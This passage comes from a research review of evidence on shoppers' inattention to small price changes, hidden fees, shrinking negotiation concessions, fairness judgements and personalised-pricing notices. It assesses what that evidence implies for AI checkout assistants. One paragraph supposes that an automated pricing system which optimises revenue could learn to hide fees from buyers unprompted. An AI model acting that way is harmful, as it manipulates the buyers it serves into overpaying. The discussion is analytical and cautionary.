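| 2014 | 8¢ | Rises | 1.62% |
| 2015 | 2¢ | Cuts | 0.12% |

In the four years with inflation above 2.5%, small price rises were more common than small cuts, with thresholds of 21 cents or more. Small cuts were more common in five of the other six years. The pattern of more small rises had also weakened by the end of the decade, from 247 of 512 product types in the first year to 146 of 524 in the last. The share of retailers with more small rises than small cuts fell from 60% to 40%.

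This decline is what one would expect if inflation caused much of the asymmetry, since the thesis's own table shows inflation falling from 3.23% to 0.12%. The thesis instead treats the decline as evidence against inflation as the cause, because it describes inflation as trending upwards.

Inflation still can't explain all of this pattern. Small price rises outnumbered small cuts in 275 product types in months when producer prices rose, and in 218 even in months when producer prices fell or stayed flat. Producer prices are only a rough guide to shop prices, though. In 2008 they fell by 4.31% while consumer prices rose by 3.84%, so some of the "deflation" months probably came during a surge in food prices.

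Inflation is a plausible cause of much of the national pattern but a poor explanation of the Chicago one. The British chains fit neither case, because their excess of small cuts extended to larger changes when inflation was high.

These swings make it hard to treat the threshold as a measure of which price changes shoppers overlook. It fell from 37 cents in 2008, with increases outnumbering cuts, to four cents in 2009, with cuts outnumbering increases. The range of changes shoppers overlook could hardly have shifted that much in a year, unless attention depends heavily on the state of the economy.

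### Booms and recessions

Levy and colleagues argue that shoppers' attention to prices depends on the economy. Earlier research had found that people shop around more and watch prices more closely when unemployment is high. If stores make small price rises because shoppers overlook them, the asymmetry should shrink in a recession and grow in a boom. To test this, they compared eight-month periods in Dominick's records, which include the US recession of 1990–91.

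| Period | Average threshold |
|---|---|
| Recession (August 1990 to March 1991) | 0.62¢ |
| Highest Chicago unemployment (December 1991 to July 1992) | 4.15¢ |
| Highest US unemployment (February to September 1992) | 3.59¢ |
| Lowest unemployment (September 1996 to April 1997) | 10.30¢ |

The boom had the higher threshold in 62 of 75 comparisons between categories. Inflation was lower in the boom than in the other periods, so it can't have caused the difference. Removing temporary sales from the data changed little. Levy and colleagues also checked the sample sizes, and the boom still had the higher threshold in 21 of the 25 comparisons where it had fewer records.

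This is the closest thing in the price records to a test of the inattention account, because it links the asymmetry to something that should affect attention. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they have data from only one chain and one business cycle. The recession also came near the start of the records and the boom at the very end, so any gradual change in Dominick's management or in how it set prices would give the same result.

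Two details favour such a trend. Unemployment averaged 6.3% in the recession and 7.6% in the worst months of 1992, so if unemployment weakened the asymmetry, it should have been weaker in 1992, but it was stronger. Chen and colleagues also report a threshold of 0.6 cents for the first 12 months, which were almost over when the recession began, so the asymmetry was already close to zero while the economy was still growing.

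Ling ran a similar test on monthly figures from the national records and concluded that the business cycle is a major influence. That influence is hard to see in the yearly figures. In 2011, small price rises outnumbered small cuts for changes of up to 30 cents. US unemployment was much lower by 2015, but small cuts then slightly outnumbered small rises.

### False changes from weekly averages

Nielsen's records give the average price customers paid during the week, which can change even when the price on the label doesn't. If a shop sells 97 jars of coffee at $4.00 and three at $3.00 to customers with coupons, the average for the week is $3.97. The records then show a three-cent cut that the shop never made, and a three-cent rise the next week if nobody uses a coupon.

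Eichenbaum, Jaimovich, Rebelo and Smith raised this objection in *How Frequent Are Small Price Changes?* (2014). In their data on actual transactions, changes of less than 1% made up 1.7% of all price changes. When they converted the same transactions into weekly averages, the share rose to 8.4%.

Ling replies that false changes should come in pairs, a cut and then a rise, and so should blur an imbalance without creating one. This is true of the coupon in the example, but not of every case. If three customers use the coupon in the first week, two in the second and one in the third, the average drops by three cents, then rises by one cent in each of the next three weeks. The record then has one small cut and three small rises. A real rise of ten cents on a Wednesday can also appear in the record as two rises of about five cents.

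Ling also tried to remove the false changes. Excluding one-cent changes increased the share of product types in which small rises were more common than small cuts from 47% to 59%. In another check, Ling dropped averages that included a fraction of a cent, along with multi-unit offers and implausibly tiny or huge changes. Small rises were then more common in 31 of 56 broader product groups and small cuts in 23, almost exactly as before. These checks are reassuring, although they would miss an average that happens to be a whole number of cents.

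To test this directly, Ling used sales receipts from two stores near Milan that belong to the same Italian chain. The receipts cover a little over a year from July 2007 and show what each customer paid, so Ling could measure the asymmetry in daily prices, then convert the same receipts into weekly averages and measure it again.

Daily prices showed no asymmetry in 22 of the 25 departments that had price changes across the two stores. The exceptions were dairy products and underwear in one store and canned food in the other.

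After the conversion to weekly averages, seven departments showed an imbalance. In four of them, the daily prices had shown none, and in one store's canned food the threshold rose from zero to 11 cents. Ling finds no statistically significant difference between the average thresholds before and after, and concludes that averaging is not the source of the pattern. With so many thresholds at zero, however, a test of averages would have little power to detect a difference. Ling also writes that both kinds of asymmetry appear in both stores, but the tables show small cuts outnumbering small increases only once, with a one-cent threshold, in one year's averaged prices for a delicatessen counter. Data from two Italian stores are weak evidence about American retailing, but on balance they support the objection that averaging can create the imbalance.

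Snir, Chen and Levy (2022), in *Zero-Ending Prices, Cognitive Convenience, and Price Rigidity*, call the Nielsen prices less suitable for their analyses because the prices are weighted averages, and use them only as a secondary check. Levy also co-wrote *Retail Price Ripples*. The two positions are less inconsistent than they look, because the 2022 study concerned the last digits of prices, which averaging garbles.

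The objection is much weaker against the older evidence, because the British prices come from shelf labels and Dominick's set one price per product each week. *Small Price Changes, Sales Volume, and Menu Cost* (Sayag, Snir and Levy, 2024) also counts only changes at Dominick's that lasted at least two weeks, which false changes rarely do. Even so, 26.6% of the changes it counts were ten cents or less. Small price changes are therefore real, and so is the asymmetry at Dominick's. It remains uncertain how much of the national asymmetry comes from averaging.

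### The cost of changing a price

Sayag and colleagues looked for an explanation for small price changes other than inattention, and found one in sales volume. A shop pays the same to change a label whether it sells one jar a week or a thousand. Economists call this expense a menu cost, after the cost of printing new restaurant menus. If a new label costs 50 cents, a three-cent price rise covers that cost within a week on a product that sells 20 jars a week, but takes about four months on a product that sells one.

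Popular products should therefore have more small price changes, and at Dominick's they did. Changes of ten cents or less made up 33.4% of price changes among the tenth of products with the highest sales, compared with 13.9% among the tenth with the lowest.

Their model makes this precise. A shop leaves its price alone until demand has shifted by more than h in either direction, where

h = (6kσ²/θ)^¼

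Here k is the cost of changing the price, σ² measures how much demand fluctuates, and θ measures how quickly profit falls when the price is wrong. In the model, stronger demand raises both sales and θ, which makes h smaller, so the shop adjusts its price more often and by less. Because h depends on the fourth root of k, k has to fall to a sixteenth of its old level before h halves.

Since h is the same in both directions, the model predicts small cuts as readily as small rises. It can explain why shops make small price changes, but not why more of them are rises than cuts. Adding inflation would make small rises more common, but Chen and colleagues point out that the imbalance should then disappear when inflation does, and at Dominick's it didn't. Ray and colleagues do get an imbalance from the cost of changing prices, but in the prices manufacturers charge shops.

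Menu costs therefore do not explain the Chicago asymmetry. However, a shop that sells a lot of a product may find a two-cent price change worth the menu cost, so a change that small does not by itself show that the shop is counting on customers to miss it.

### What the records leave out

None of these studies observed shoppers. Chen and colleagues proposed inattention as a hypothesis, and the only customer in their paper is a 30-year-old Minnesotan whom the Associated Press had interviewed in 2001 about the price of cereal. He doubted that he would notice an extra six or seven cents a box, but he also expressed indifference, saying that a few cents was no big deal.

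No one observed a pricing manager setting prices, either. To establish what a seller intended, an investigator would need its pricing rules, its internal messages or the objective it gave its software.

Shoppers' losses are also difficult to estimate. Ling calculates that an extra 17 cents on an average basket of $34.50 could increase a grocer's profit by as much as 28%, because grocers keep only about 1.7% of sales as profit. This assumes that every basket costs 17 cents more and that no customer buys less, which Ling describes as an extreme condition. Ling also values the small changes in the national records at more than $602 million. That sum adds the price cuts to the rises instead of subtracting them. It also leaves out how many units the stores sold, since it works out at about seven cents per change. An estimate of shoppers' losses would need those quantities and the price each store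 would have charged if its customers had been paying attention.

Personalised prices would be nearly invisible in such data. If a store charged one customer $7.99 for coffee and another $8.29, Nielsen's record would show only the average, $8.14. The Italian receipts do show customers paying different prices for the same item on the same day, because some had coupons, but Ling replaced each day's prices with their median to study the store's list price. The British chains set their prices nationally, so their data contained no such differences between customers.

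The records are also old. Dominick's went out of business in 2013, and the newest price in the analysis by Ling and colleagues is from 2015, although they published it in December 2025 and argue that it shows these pricing practices are relevant today.

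## What buyers notice in experiments on prices, fees and concessions

Experiments show that shoppers often misremember prices and that buyers can spend more when a seller reveals a fee late. But the clearest effects on spending come from charges of about 7% to 15%, which are much larger than most price ripples. In bargaining, a buyer can lose money even when she notices every concession.

### What shoppers remember about prices

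*Not all price endings are created equal* (Levy, Snir and colleagues, 2020) reports two tests of whether people notice price differences. In the first, 206 students at Texas A&M University compared pairs of figures on a screen, such as 3.45 and 3.75, which were either equal or differed in one digit. The instructions called the figures prices for some students and numbers for others. A random tenth of the students could earn up to $10, minus $1 for each mistake and $5 for each second their average response time exceeded one second.

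Participants took about a second to compare each pair of figures. Even with both figures in view and money at stake, they got 11% of the 55,346 comparisons wrong.

Stores often end prices in 9, and shoppers tend to take that ending as a sign of a low price. The students were 4 percentage points less accurate at comparing two prices when the higher one ended in 9. The ending made no reliable difference when they compared plain numbers, so the mistakes probably came from what people associate with such prices rather than from difficulty reading a 9.

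A shopper in a store has a harder task, because she has to remember the price from her last trip. In the second test, student interviewers stopped 365 people leaving three Israeli supermarkets. The shoppers marked which of 52 products they had bought on both this trip and the previous one, and said whether each price had risen, fallen or stayed the same. They were right 65.3% of the time.

The shoppers would have been right more often if they had answered "unchanged" every time. Of the 6,031 answers in the analysis, only 639 concerned price rises and 581 concerned cuts, so always answering "unchanged" would have been right about 80% of the time. The shoppers gave about 2,090 wrong answers, which means they were right about 65% of the time. Even if they got all 1,220 real changes wrong, they must also have reported a change for at least 18% of the prices that had stayed the same.

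The supermarket shoppers remembered prices poorly, but their mistakes don't quite fit the inattention account. Many thought a price had changed when it hadn't. A store gains nothing from that mistake, and it loses a sale if a shopper leaves the coffee on the shelf because she wrongly believes its price has gone up.

The main finding is that shoppers were 11 percentage points less likely to notice a price rise if the new price ended in 9. The ending made no clear difference to whether they noticed a cut. The effect on rises was largest, at 22 points, when the old price ended in another digit, as in a rise from $4.05 to $4.09. In an online appendix, Levy and colleagues repeated the analysis, this time comparing each shopper's answers only with her other answers. The overall effect on rises shrank to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of switching to a 9 persisted,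 at 17 points.

Shoppers were more likely to report larger percentage changes, as the inattention account predicts. For a change of a given size, though, they were more accurate if the first or last digit had changed than if a middle digit had. A rise from $4.39 to $4.49 changes only a middle digit and keeps the 9, so it may be easier to miss than a rise of similar size that changes the first or last digit.

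Prices at Dominick's fit the same idea. A price ending in 9 still ended in 9 after 62% of increases and 57% of cuts. With temporary sales excluded, the figures were 71% and 42%.

The survey gives less support to the popular claim that retailers use many small cuts to seem cheaper. People who noticed a price rise generally remembered it correctly, but some who noticed a cut remembered it as a rise. Penny cuts may therefore do little to make a store seem cheaper unless it advertises them.

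The survey probably understates how often people notice price rises, because it covers only products they bought. A shopper who saw the new price of coffee and put the bag back wasn't asked about coffee. The survey also can't distinguish someone who never saw a change from someone who saw it, didn't mind and had forgotten it by the exit.

### Several small changes or one large one

Mazumdar and Jun (1993), in *Consumer Evaluations of Multiple Versus Single Price Change*, studied how people feel about price changes they do notice. People preferred several price cuts to one cut of the same total, and disliked several rises more than one rise of the same total.

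This fits a theory by the economist Richard Thaler, in which each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose the pleasure of saving x dollars is √x. Four separate $1 cuts then give 4 units of pleasure, while one $4 cut gives 2. By the same arithmetic, four $1 rises are twice as painful as one $4 rise.

A buyer who notices all four small rises is therefore more annoyed than she would have been by one large rise. Under the theory, a seller should make many small cuts around one large rise, so that buyers experience several separate gains and only one loss. This supports the popular account, as long as shoppers learn of the cuts.

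The result concerns how people evaluate price changes, not what they buy. The changes also came all at once. If a store raises prices weeks apart, buyers may get used to each new price before the next increase.

### A tax that shoppers know about but leave out

Most American stores leave sales tax off the shelf label and add it at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers allow for the tax. For three weeks in 2006, they put extra tags on about 750 cosmetics, hair care accessories and deodorants in one Californian supermarket. Each tag showed the price, the 7.375% tax and the total, all of which shoppers could have worked out for themselves.

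Weekly sales fell by an average of 1.30 units in each tagged product category, while sales of other toiletries in the same store rose by 0.84. In two similar stores without the tags, sales of the same two groups of products changed by nearly the same amount. Allowing for both comparisons, Chetty and colleagues estimate that the tags reduced sales by 2.2 units from a base of 29, or 7.6%.

To interpret that figure, they compared it with the effect of an ordinary price rise. A 1% rise in these products' prices reduced sales by about 1.59%, so a visible rise of 7.375% would have reduced them by about 11.7%. The share of the tax that shoppers were already taking into account is therefore

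θ = 1 − 7.6/(1.59 × 7.375) ≈ 0.35

In other words, without the tags, shoppers reacted to the tax as if it were about a third of its real size.

The shoppers knew about the sales tax. When the researchers asked grocery shoppers which of eight products were taxable, the typical shopper got seven right. In a separate check, students looked at a photograph of the shelf and wrote down what two products would cost at the till. Only 18% came within 25 cents of the correct total with the ordinary labels, compared with 75% with the new tags, which showed the price including tax.

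Suddenly seeing 750 new tags may itself have put some customers off. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline result suggests. When Chetty and colleagues repeated the calculation for thousands of combinations of stores, weeks and products without the new tags, about 7% showed a fall in sales at least as large as the one in the experiment, or 4% when they measured sales by revenue.

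They therefore looked for the same effect in American beer sales from 1970 to 2003. Beer carries an excise tax, which is included in the posted price, and usually a sales tax, which shops add at the till. When the excise tax raised the price by 1%, people drank about 0.87% less beer, but an equal rise in sales tax reduced consumption by only 0.20%. Part of the gap arises because sales tax also makes other goods more expensive. Correcting for that raises the sales tax figure to 0.33%, still well below 0.87%. The difference remained three years after a tax change, so people did not simply need time to learn the new rate.

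The tax on a $5 deodorant is 37 cents, which is larger than the price changes in the inattention account. But shoppers can leave the tax out without forgetting anything. Even a shopper who knows about the tax and can see the price tends not to add them together.

### Fees on the last screen

In the summer of 2015, StubHub, an American website where people resell event tickets, showed buyers the full price, including its fee of about 15%, from the first page. In late August it began hiding the fee from a random half of its US visitors until checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results, which cover several million users.

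Visitors who saw the fee late spent 21% more on average, and were 14% more likely to buy at least once. Those who bought also chose more expensive seats, closer to the stage. Since the fee is a percentage, hiding it takes $15 off the apparent price of a $100 seat but $45 off a $300 one, which makes the price difference between them look smaller. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the extra revenue to these upgrades.

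The buyers saw the fee before they paid. In the late-fee group, 28.0% of visitors who looked at an event selected a ticket, compared with 23.6% of the others. On the final page, where the fee appeared, 18.5% of the late-fee group bought, compared with 33.4% of the others. Many people evidently noticed the fee and left, but enough stayed to raise sales overall.

StubHub therefore profited from buyers who did learn of the charge, but late. Blake and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to give up a ticket they had already chosen, or didn't want to search again. The late-fee group went back to other listings more often, and had to take each ticket to the checkout to see its full price.

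Experience helped, but not much:

| Earlier visits to StubHub | Share of visitors | Extra spending with late fees | Extra likelihood of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 67% | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 27% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 10 or more | 6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |

StubHub counted visits with cookies, which many people delete, so some of its "new" visitors had probably used the site before. The table may therefore understate the benefit of experience. Customers who had bought when fees were shown late were slightly more likely to return than those who had bought when fees were shown early, but that comparison leaves out everyone who saw the fee and left without buying.

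An earlier trial points the same way. In 2012, StubHub normally showed its fee of about 10% only late in the purchase, but for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches it showed the full price from the start. Visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, although with so few matches the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.076).

Blake and colleagues also discuss a trial with a different outcome, in which a large German cinema hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. Among more than 34,000 customers, hiding the surcharge led more people to start a purchase but also more to drop out when they saw it, and the two effects cancelled out. Someone who wants to see a particular film has little to compare, so the surcharge may be easy to judge when it appears. A StubHub buyer has to reconsider a whole list of seats, all priced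 without the fee. This is a plausible explanation for the different outcomes, but neither trial tested it.

After the 2015 experiment, StubHub moved the whole site to late fees.

### Concessions that get smaller

*Unilateral concessions from the other party* (Kwon and Weingart, 2004) studied how people interpret the concessions they notice when bargaining, by varying whether the other side conceded immediately, gradually or late. In a written scenario, the timing affected how much people thought the object was worth and how satisfied they were with the other side and the outcome. People's beliefs about why the other side had conceded also affected these judgements, and those beliefs depended partly on whether the other side credited their negotiating skill or pointed to outside constraints. The findings concern how people judged a deal, not the price they paid, and a role-playing experiment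 reproduced only some of them.

People can value a concession more when they are credited with winning it, even when nothing is for sale. In *Acknowledging The Other Side In Negotiation* (2008), students who favoured legalising marijuana each bargained with an actor posing as an opponent of legalisation. Students whom the actor credited with winning a concession thought it was larger, were more likely to accept it and liked the actor more. A seller could give buyers similar credit for any discount at no cost.

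*The impact of concession patterns on negotiations* (Tey, Schaerer and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies with 2,311 people. Participants asked for less when the other side's concessions got steadily smaller, because they inferred that the other side was close to its limit. The researchers describe several of the studies in INSEAD Knowledge's *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds*.

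In one experiment, MBA students negotiated the rent of a flat, advertised at $1,500 a month, with a programmed landlord. For some students the landlord's price fell in equal steps, to $1,400, $1,300 and $1,200. For others it fell in smaller and smaller steps, to $1,300, $1,225 and $1,200. Both groups faced a price of $1,200 when they made their last offer. The first group offered $811 on average and the second $879, about 8% more.

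The design probably understates the gap. The negotiation ended as soon as a student offered more than the landlord's next price. Those prices were lower in the second group, so more of the generous bidders in that group should have finished before the last round.

A study with a $1,500 second-hand laptop compared concessions that shrank at different rates. The buyers' average last offer was $909 after equal concessions, $957 when the concessions shrank slowly, $975 when they shrank at a moderate rate and $937 when a huge first concession was followed by tiny ones. The pattern works only if the buyer notices it, but if the first cut is too large, she may conclude that the original price was never serious.

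Another study comes closer to comparing several small concessions with one large one. Executive MBA students negotiated a signing bonus by email. Some recruiters raised their offer from $20,000 to $23,000 in one step, while others reached $23,000 by adding $2,000, then $750, then $250. Candidates asked for an average of $28,161 after the single step and $23,650 after the three shrinking steps.

Most of these figures are counteroffers, not final prices, although Tey and colleagues report that shrinking concessions also led to worse deals in one study. People rarely use the tactic unprompted. Of 150 professionals who planned a series of offers, 40% chose equal steps and only 6% chose shrinking ones. But the landlord and the laptop seller were simple bots with fixed lists of prices, so software can use the tactic without any conversational skill.

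A seller can also concede too little. In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) had participants negotiate with a trained confederate who followed set patterns of concessions. Stingy concessions made the negotiation more likely to end without a deal, because people became angry and doubted that the other side wanted an agreement. The smaller total value of the concessions caused this, not the failure to return a favour. In the flat and laptop studies, the seller could give up the same total in either pattern, so the tactic need not carry the same risk.

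### Six concessions and a worse deal

A hypothetical buyer negotiates for a sofa first offered at $1,200. The seller makes six successive concessions totaling $150 ($60, $40, $25, $15, $7 and $3), and the buyer accepts at $1,050. Another shop sells the same sofa on the same terms at a posted price of $999, so she has paid $51 more than she needed to.

She noticed all six price changes and added them up correctly, but she mistakenly compared the final price with the seller's opening offer, which the seller could have set at any level. If the seller had opened at $1,300 and conceded $250, she would have paid the same $1,050 and might have felt even better about it.

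By the square-root measure used earlier, six separate concessions give the buyer about 27 units of pleasure, compared with about 12 for a single $150 discount. Because the concessions shrink, $1,050 also seems close to the seller's limit. It may be, but that limit doesn't affect what the other shop charges.

Tey and colleagues found that people could protect themselves by thinking of a target before negotiating. If this buyer had looked up the posted price and set $999 as her limit, she would have had a reason to walk away after the sixth concession.

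### Which evidence bears on checkout assistants

The experiments measured different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied or compared | Effect | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli shoppers | Whether a price rise ended in 9 | 11 points less likely to notice it | Memory |
| Tax tags | Whether labels showed the 7.375% tax | 7.6% fewer units sold with tags | Purchases |
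| StubHub, 2015 | Whether the 15% fee appeared early or late | 14% more likely to buy and 21% more spent with late fees | Purchases |
| Flat and laptop | Whether concessions shrank or stayed equal | Last offers 7–8% higher with shrinking concessions | Offers to a bot |

In both experiments on purchases, hiding each percentage point of the price changed the number of purchases by roughly 1%. If that held for a five-cent rise on a $4.00 product, which is 1.25%, hiding the rise would keep the store from losing a little over 1% of its sales. But neither experiment tested a charge that small, and a tax or fee that the buyer has to add is different from a shelf price that already includes the rise.

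The StubHub experiment is the strongest reason for concern about checkout assistants. It measured real purchases, and StubHub changed only when buyers saw a fee, which an assistant could also do in every sale. StubHub could compare the revenue from two displays and choose the more profitable one without knowing why buyers spent more. An automated system that tested different sequences and kept whichever earned most could end up hiding fees in the same way, even if nobody had told it to.

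The recall survey is weaker evidence, because it shows that shoppers have a poor idea of how prices have changed but not that their mistakes cost them money. The concession experiments are more relevant to agents that bargain, though the buyers in them were mostly responding to imaginary purchases.

How well the StubHub result would apply to a shopping assistant depends on how easily buyers can compare full prices. A buyer whose assistant recommends a single product is in much the same position as the German cinemagoers, who were no more likely to buy when the surcharge came late. But if she has to ask for the full price of each alternative separately, comparing them could take even longer than on StubHub.

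## What buyers think fair, and what disclosure does

Most buyers accept a price rise that covers a seller's higher costs and resent one that exploits their need. Some stop buying from a seller they consider unfair, but first they have to find out what it did. A notice about personalised prices could tell them, but when researchers put such notices in a simulated online shop, most people did not remember seeing one.

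### Higher costs excuse a price rise

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) asked 107 people by telephone about a hypothetical hardware store that raised its price for snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, they report that 82% thought the store had acted unfairly.

The researchers phoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985 and read them short stories about shops, landlords and employers. Respondents rated each action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The percentages here combine "unfair" and "very unfair". Different people heard stories that differed in a single detail, so nobody could adjust one answer to match the other.

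| What the seller does | Share who think it unfair |
|---|---|
| A grocer pays 30 cents more for each lettuce and charges 30 cents more | 21% |
| A factory's cost of making a $200 table falls by $20, and it keeps the price at $200 | 47% |
| A grocery chain charges 5% more in the one community where it has no competitor | 76% |
| A grocer hears that wholesale peanut butter has gone up and raises the price of jars already in stock | 79% |
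| A landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job near the house, and adds $40 to the monthly rent | 91% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers by a principle they call dual entitlement. Buyers feel entitled to a reference price, usually the last price they paid or the going rate, and think the seller is entitled to its usual profit. A seller may therefore raise prices to protect its profit, but not to increase its profit at the buyer's expense. The lettuce grocer's price increase only keeps its profit the same, whereas the hardware store gains the $5 its customer loses. The table factory earns more without charging anyone more, which may be why opinion was so divided.

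Under this principle, a store that adds three cents to a price only because shoppers won't react is behaving unfairly, however small the amount. Kahneman and colleagues found some support for the idea that the amount matters little. When they told other respondents that the grocery chain charged 10% or 15% more instead of 5%, the answers hardly changed. But they did not test an increase as small as 1%, and people may find a few cents too trivial to call unfair.

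None of these sellers relied on customers failing to notice, but the economist Julio Rotemberg discusses a closer case. He argues that consumers know many people don't make the best purchases for themselves, and that they are angry at firms that take advantage of this. He uses the idea to explain why the public supports laws against price gouging, so he is interpreting political opinion, not measuring how shoppers react to small price rises.

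The cost excuse is also easy to abuse, because shoppers can't see a grocer's invoices. If a grocer pays two cents more for a bag of coffee beans and raises the price by five, a customer who has read about a bad coffee harvest may consider the whole increase justified.

Sellers can make the same increase look fairer by presenting it differently. In another pair of stories, a popular car was in short supply. When a dealer who had been selling it at list price began charging $200 more, 71% of respondents thought it unfair, but only 42% thought it unfair when a dealer ended a $200 discount and went back to list price. Both changes raise the price by $200, but many people seem to regard the withdrawn discount as a bonus that ended.

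Capobianco (2021), an OECD official, notes in a presentation that consumers also seem to accept personalised prices more readily when they are presented as discounts. A store could therefore set a high list price for coffee, give nearly everyone a discount, and charge an inattentive customer more by giving her a smaller one.

People also get used to new prices. Kahneman and colleagues stress that a reference price matters because it is normal, not because it is just, and that terms people first consider unfair may in time become the new reference. In *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, Xu (2026) randomly assigned over 800 vending machines to different price levels for three to six months, then gave them all the same discounted prices. The prices customers had seen earlier affected how much they bought later. After a price increase, fewer people came to the machines at first, but their numbers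 then recovered, so any resentment behind the dip didn't last.

### What customers do when they learn they paid more

People who call a price unfair in a telephone survey give up nothing by saying so. Kahneman and colleagues also asked people what they would do if a nearby drugstore raised its prices while its competitor was temporarily closed, and 68% said they would switch to a store five minutes further away, though this is only a stated intention. In an experiment with real money, about three-quarters of students chose to split $10 evenly with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly rather than $12 with one who had not, giving up a dollar each to avoid rewarding the unfair person.

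The best evidence on actual purchases comes from *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (2010). Anderson and Simester followed more than 50,000 customers of one retailer for 28 months to learn how people react when they buy something and later see the same retailer selling it for less. The retailer sent out two versions of a test catalogue. The trade magazine JCK reports that one offered discounts of more than 60% and the other 34%.

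Sending customers a catalogue with deeper discounts reduced their orders over the next 28 months by 14.8%, compared with sending one with smaller discounts, according to JCK. It also raised the share who never ordered again from 27.1% to 34%.

The retailer's most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and at the highest prices, reacted most strongly. Anderson and Simester report that revenue from these customers fell by an average of over $90 each, and that the retailer's overall profit fell by about $155,000. They describe the fall as an apparent boycott, rather than a result of people stocking up at the low prices, because it lasted throughout the 28 months and affected other products too. JCK reports a smaller effect at a clothing retailer, where orders fell by 4% after some 110,000 customers received a catalogue with discounts averaging 45%.

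This shows that customers can punish a retailer for a price difference, at some cost to the retailer. But the difference was far larger than a price ripple, and the retailer had posted the evidence to customers' homes. These customers had also paid more than the retailer charged later, not more than other people were paying at the time.

The same researchers, Anderson and Simester, had earlier studied the second situation in *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair* (2008). They tested what happened when a mail-order firm charged more for larger sizes of women's clothes. Customers who needed the larger sizes reacted badly, and the firm's gross profit fell by 6% to 8%. The firm could have justified the higher prices by the extra cloth in larger garments, and the Canadian respondents accepted that kind of reason. The customers who needed those sizes still saw the extra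 charge as unfair.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination*, customers were less likely to buy if the seller charged them more than another customer, but more likely to buy if it charged them less. This held whether the price was above or below what they were willing to pay. Customers were not generally antagonised by unequal prices, so a seller who reveals them may lose sales among customers charged more and gain sales among those charged less.

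### Prices based on personal data

People are much less forgiving in surveys. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price*, asked two representative samples of the Dutch population, 1,233 and 1,202 people, about a list of pricing practices. A vast majority thought it unfair and unacceptable for online stores to charge customers different prices, and wanted a ban. Discussing their surveys again in *Personalised Pricing* (2021), they add that most people thought a store doing this should tell its customers.

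Their respondents disliked some decades-old company practices almost as much, which suggests that software isn't people's main objection. In the Canadian survey, 91% of respondents condemned the landlord's rent increase, though he needed no computer to work out that a tenant with a job nearby was unlikely to move. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people find it exceptionally offensive when a seller deliberately exploits one person's dependence.

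The reason for an unequal price also matters. Most respondents (62%) found it acceptable for a landlord to charge more for flats in one of two otherwise identical buildings because that building's foundations had cost more. The difference in rent reflected the building, not anything the landlord had learned about the tenants.

The Canadian and Dutch surveys provide only indirect evidence on whether software itself makes a price seem less fair, because they compare different practices. To test this directly, researchers would have to describe the same price rise to one group as a manager's decision and to another as a program's.

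Opinion in the United States seems equally hostile, at least once someone has explained the practice. *Economic Liberties Unveils New Focus Group Research* (American Economic Liberties Project, 2026) describes discussions with people from closely contested congressional districts. Participants were largely unfamiliar with the term "surveillance pricing" at first, but opposed the practice immediately after a brief explanation, calling it discriminatory and manipulative. The group that commissioned the research campaigns against surveillance pricing, and focus groups are a poor way to estimate how many people hold a view. Still, the participants' initial unfamiliarity is informative, because people can't resent a practice in their own shopping if they have never heard of it.

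### Notices that most people miss

A notice is meant to fix this by telling shoppers about personalised pricing when it affects them. *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing* (Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment the OECD commissioned to test whether this works. The researchers recruited 210 adults in Dublin in October 2019 and another 210 in Santiago, Chile, in March 2020.

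Participants first did a task that revealed personal information related to what they might be willing to pay. They then shopped in a simulated online store, and some of the purchases were real. Two retailers sold equivalent items on separate browser tabs, and one personalised some of its prices, up or down. Participants could therefore avoid every surcharge and get every discount by checking the other tab.

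A third of the participants repeatedly saw a notice that the retailer had used their personal data to calculate its prices. Another third saw the same notice with a warning that their prices might be higher or lower than other people's. The rest saw no notice.

Afterwards, between 6% and 38% of participants in Dublin recalled seeing a notice, depending on its wording and on how strictly the researchers defined recall. In Santiago the range was 4% to 15%. The notices had at most a negligible effect on whether participants realised that prices were personalised, and Julienne and colleagues found no effect on what participants bought. Where the personalised tab was more expensive, participants paid on average 2% more than they would have on the other tab.

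An extra 2% on a $4.00 bag of coffee is eight cents, so people in this experiment overpaid by little more than a small price fluctuation. The result doesn't show that they would have ignored a notice about a 30% surcharge.

The samples were also small. With about 70 people in each group, if half would otherwise answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the estimated effect on that answer has a margin of error of around 17 percentage points. The spending results are more precise because each person made several purchases. But the abstract of the OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* reports only that the experiment could not confirm a significant effect on purchases, which is a more cautious claim than the one in Julienne and colleagues' summary.

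The same participants overwhelmingly rated personalised pricing unfair when the researchers described it to them, even if it gave the customer a discount. Two-thirds of those in Dublin and just over half in Santiago thought it should not be allowed, though they had just failed to avoid it when the alternative was one tab away.

### A notice nobody could skip

In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) tested how people respond to a notice once they have understood it. Participants had up to four chances to buy a $10 Walmart gift card. The price started at $7, rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. This pricing rule is a crude version of software that raises a customer's price as long as she keeps buying.

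Under this rule, it pays to refuse a good offer. Suppose someone values the card at $9 and plays four rounds. If she buys whenever the price is below $9, she pays $7, then $8, refuses at $9 and buys again at $8, for a total gain of $4. If she refuses twice, the price drops to $5, and she can then buy at $5 and $6 for a total gain of $7. (The actual stakes were lower, because each participant had only a one-in-ten chance of receiving the outcome of a single round.)

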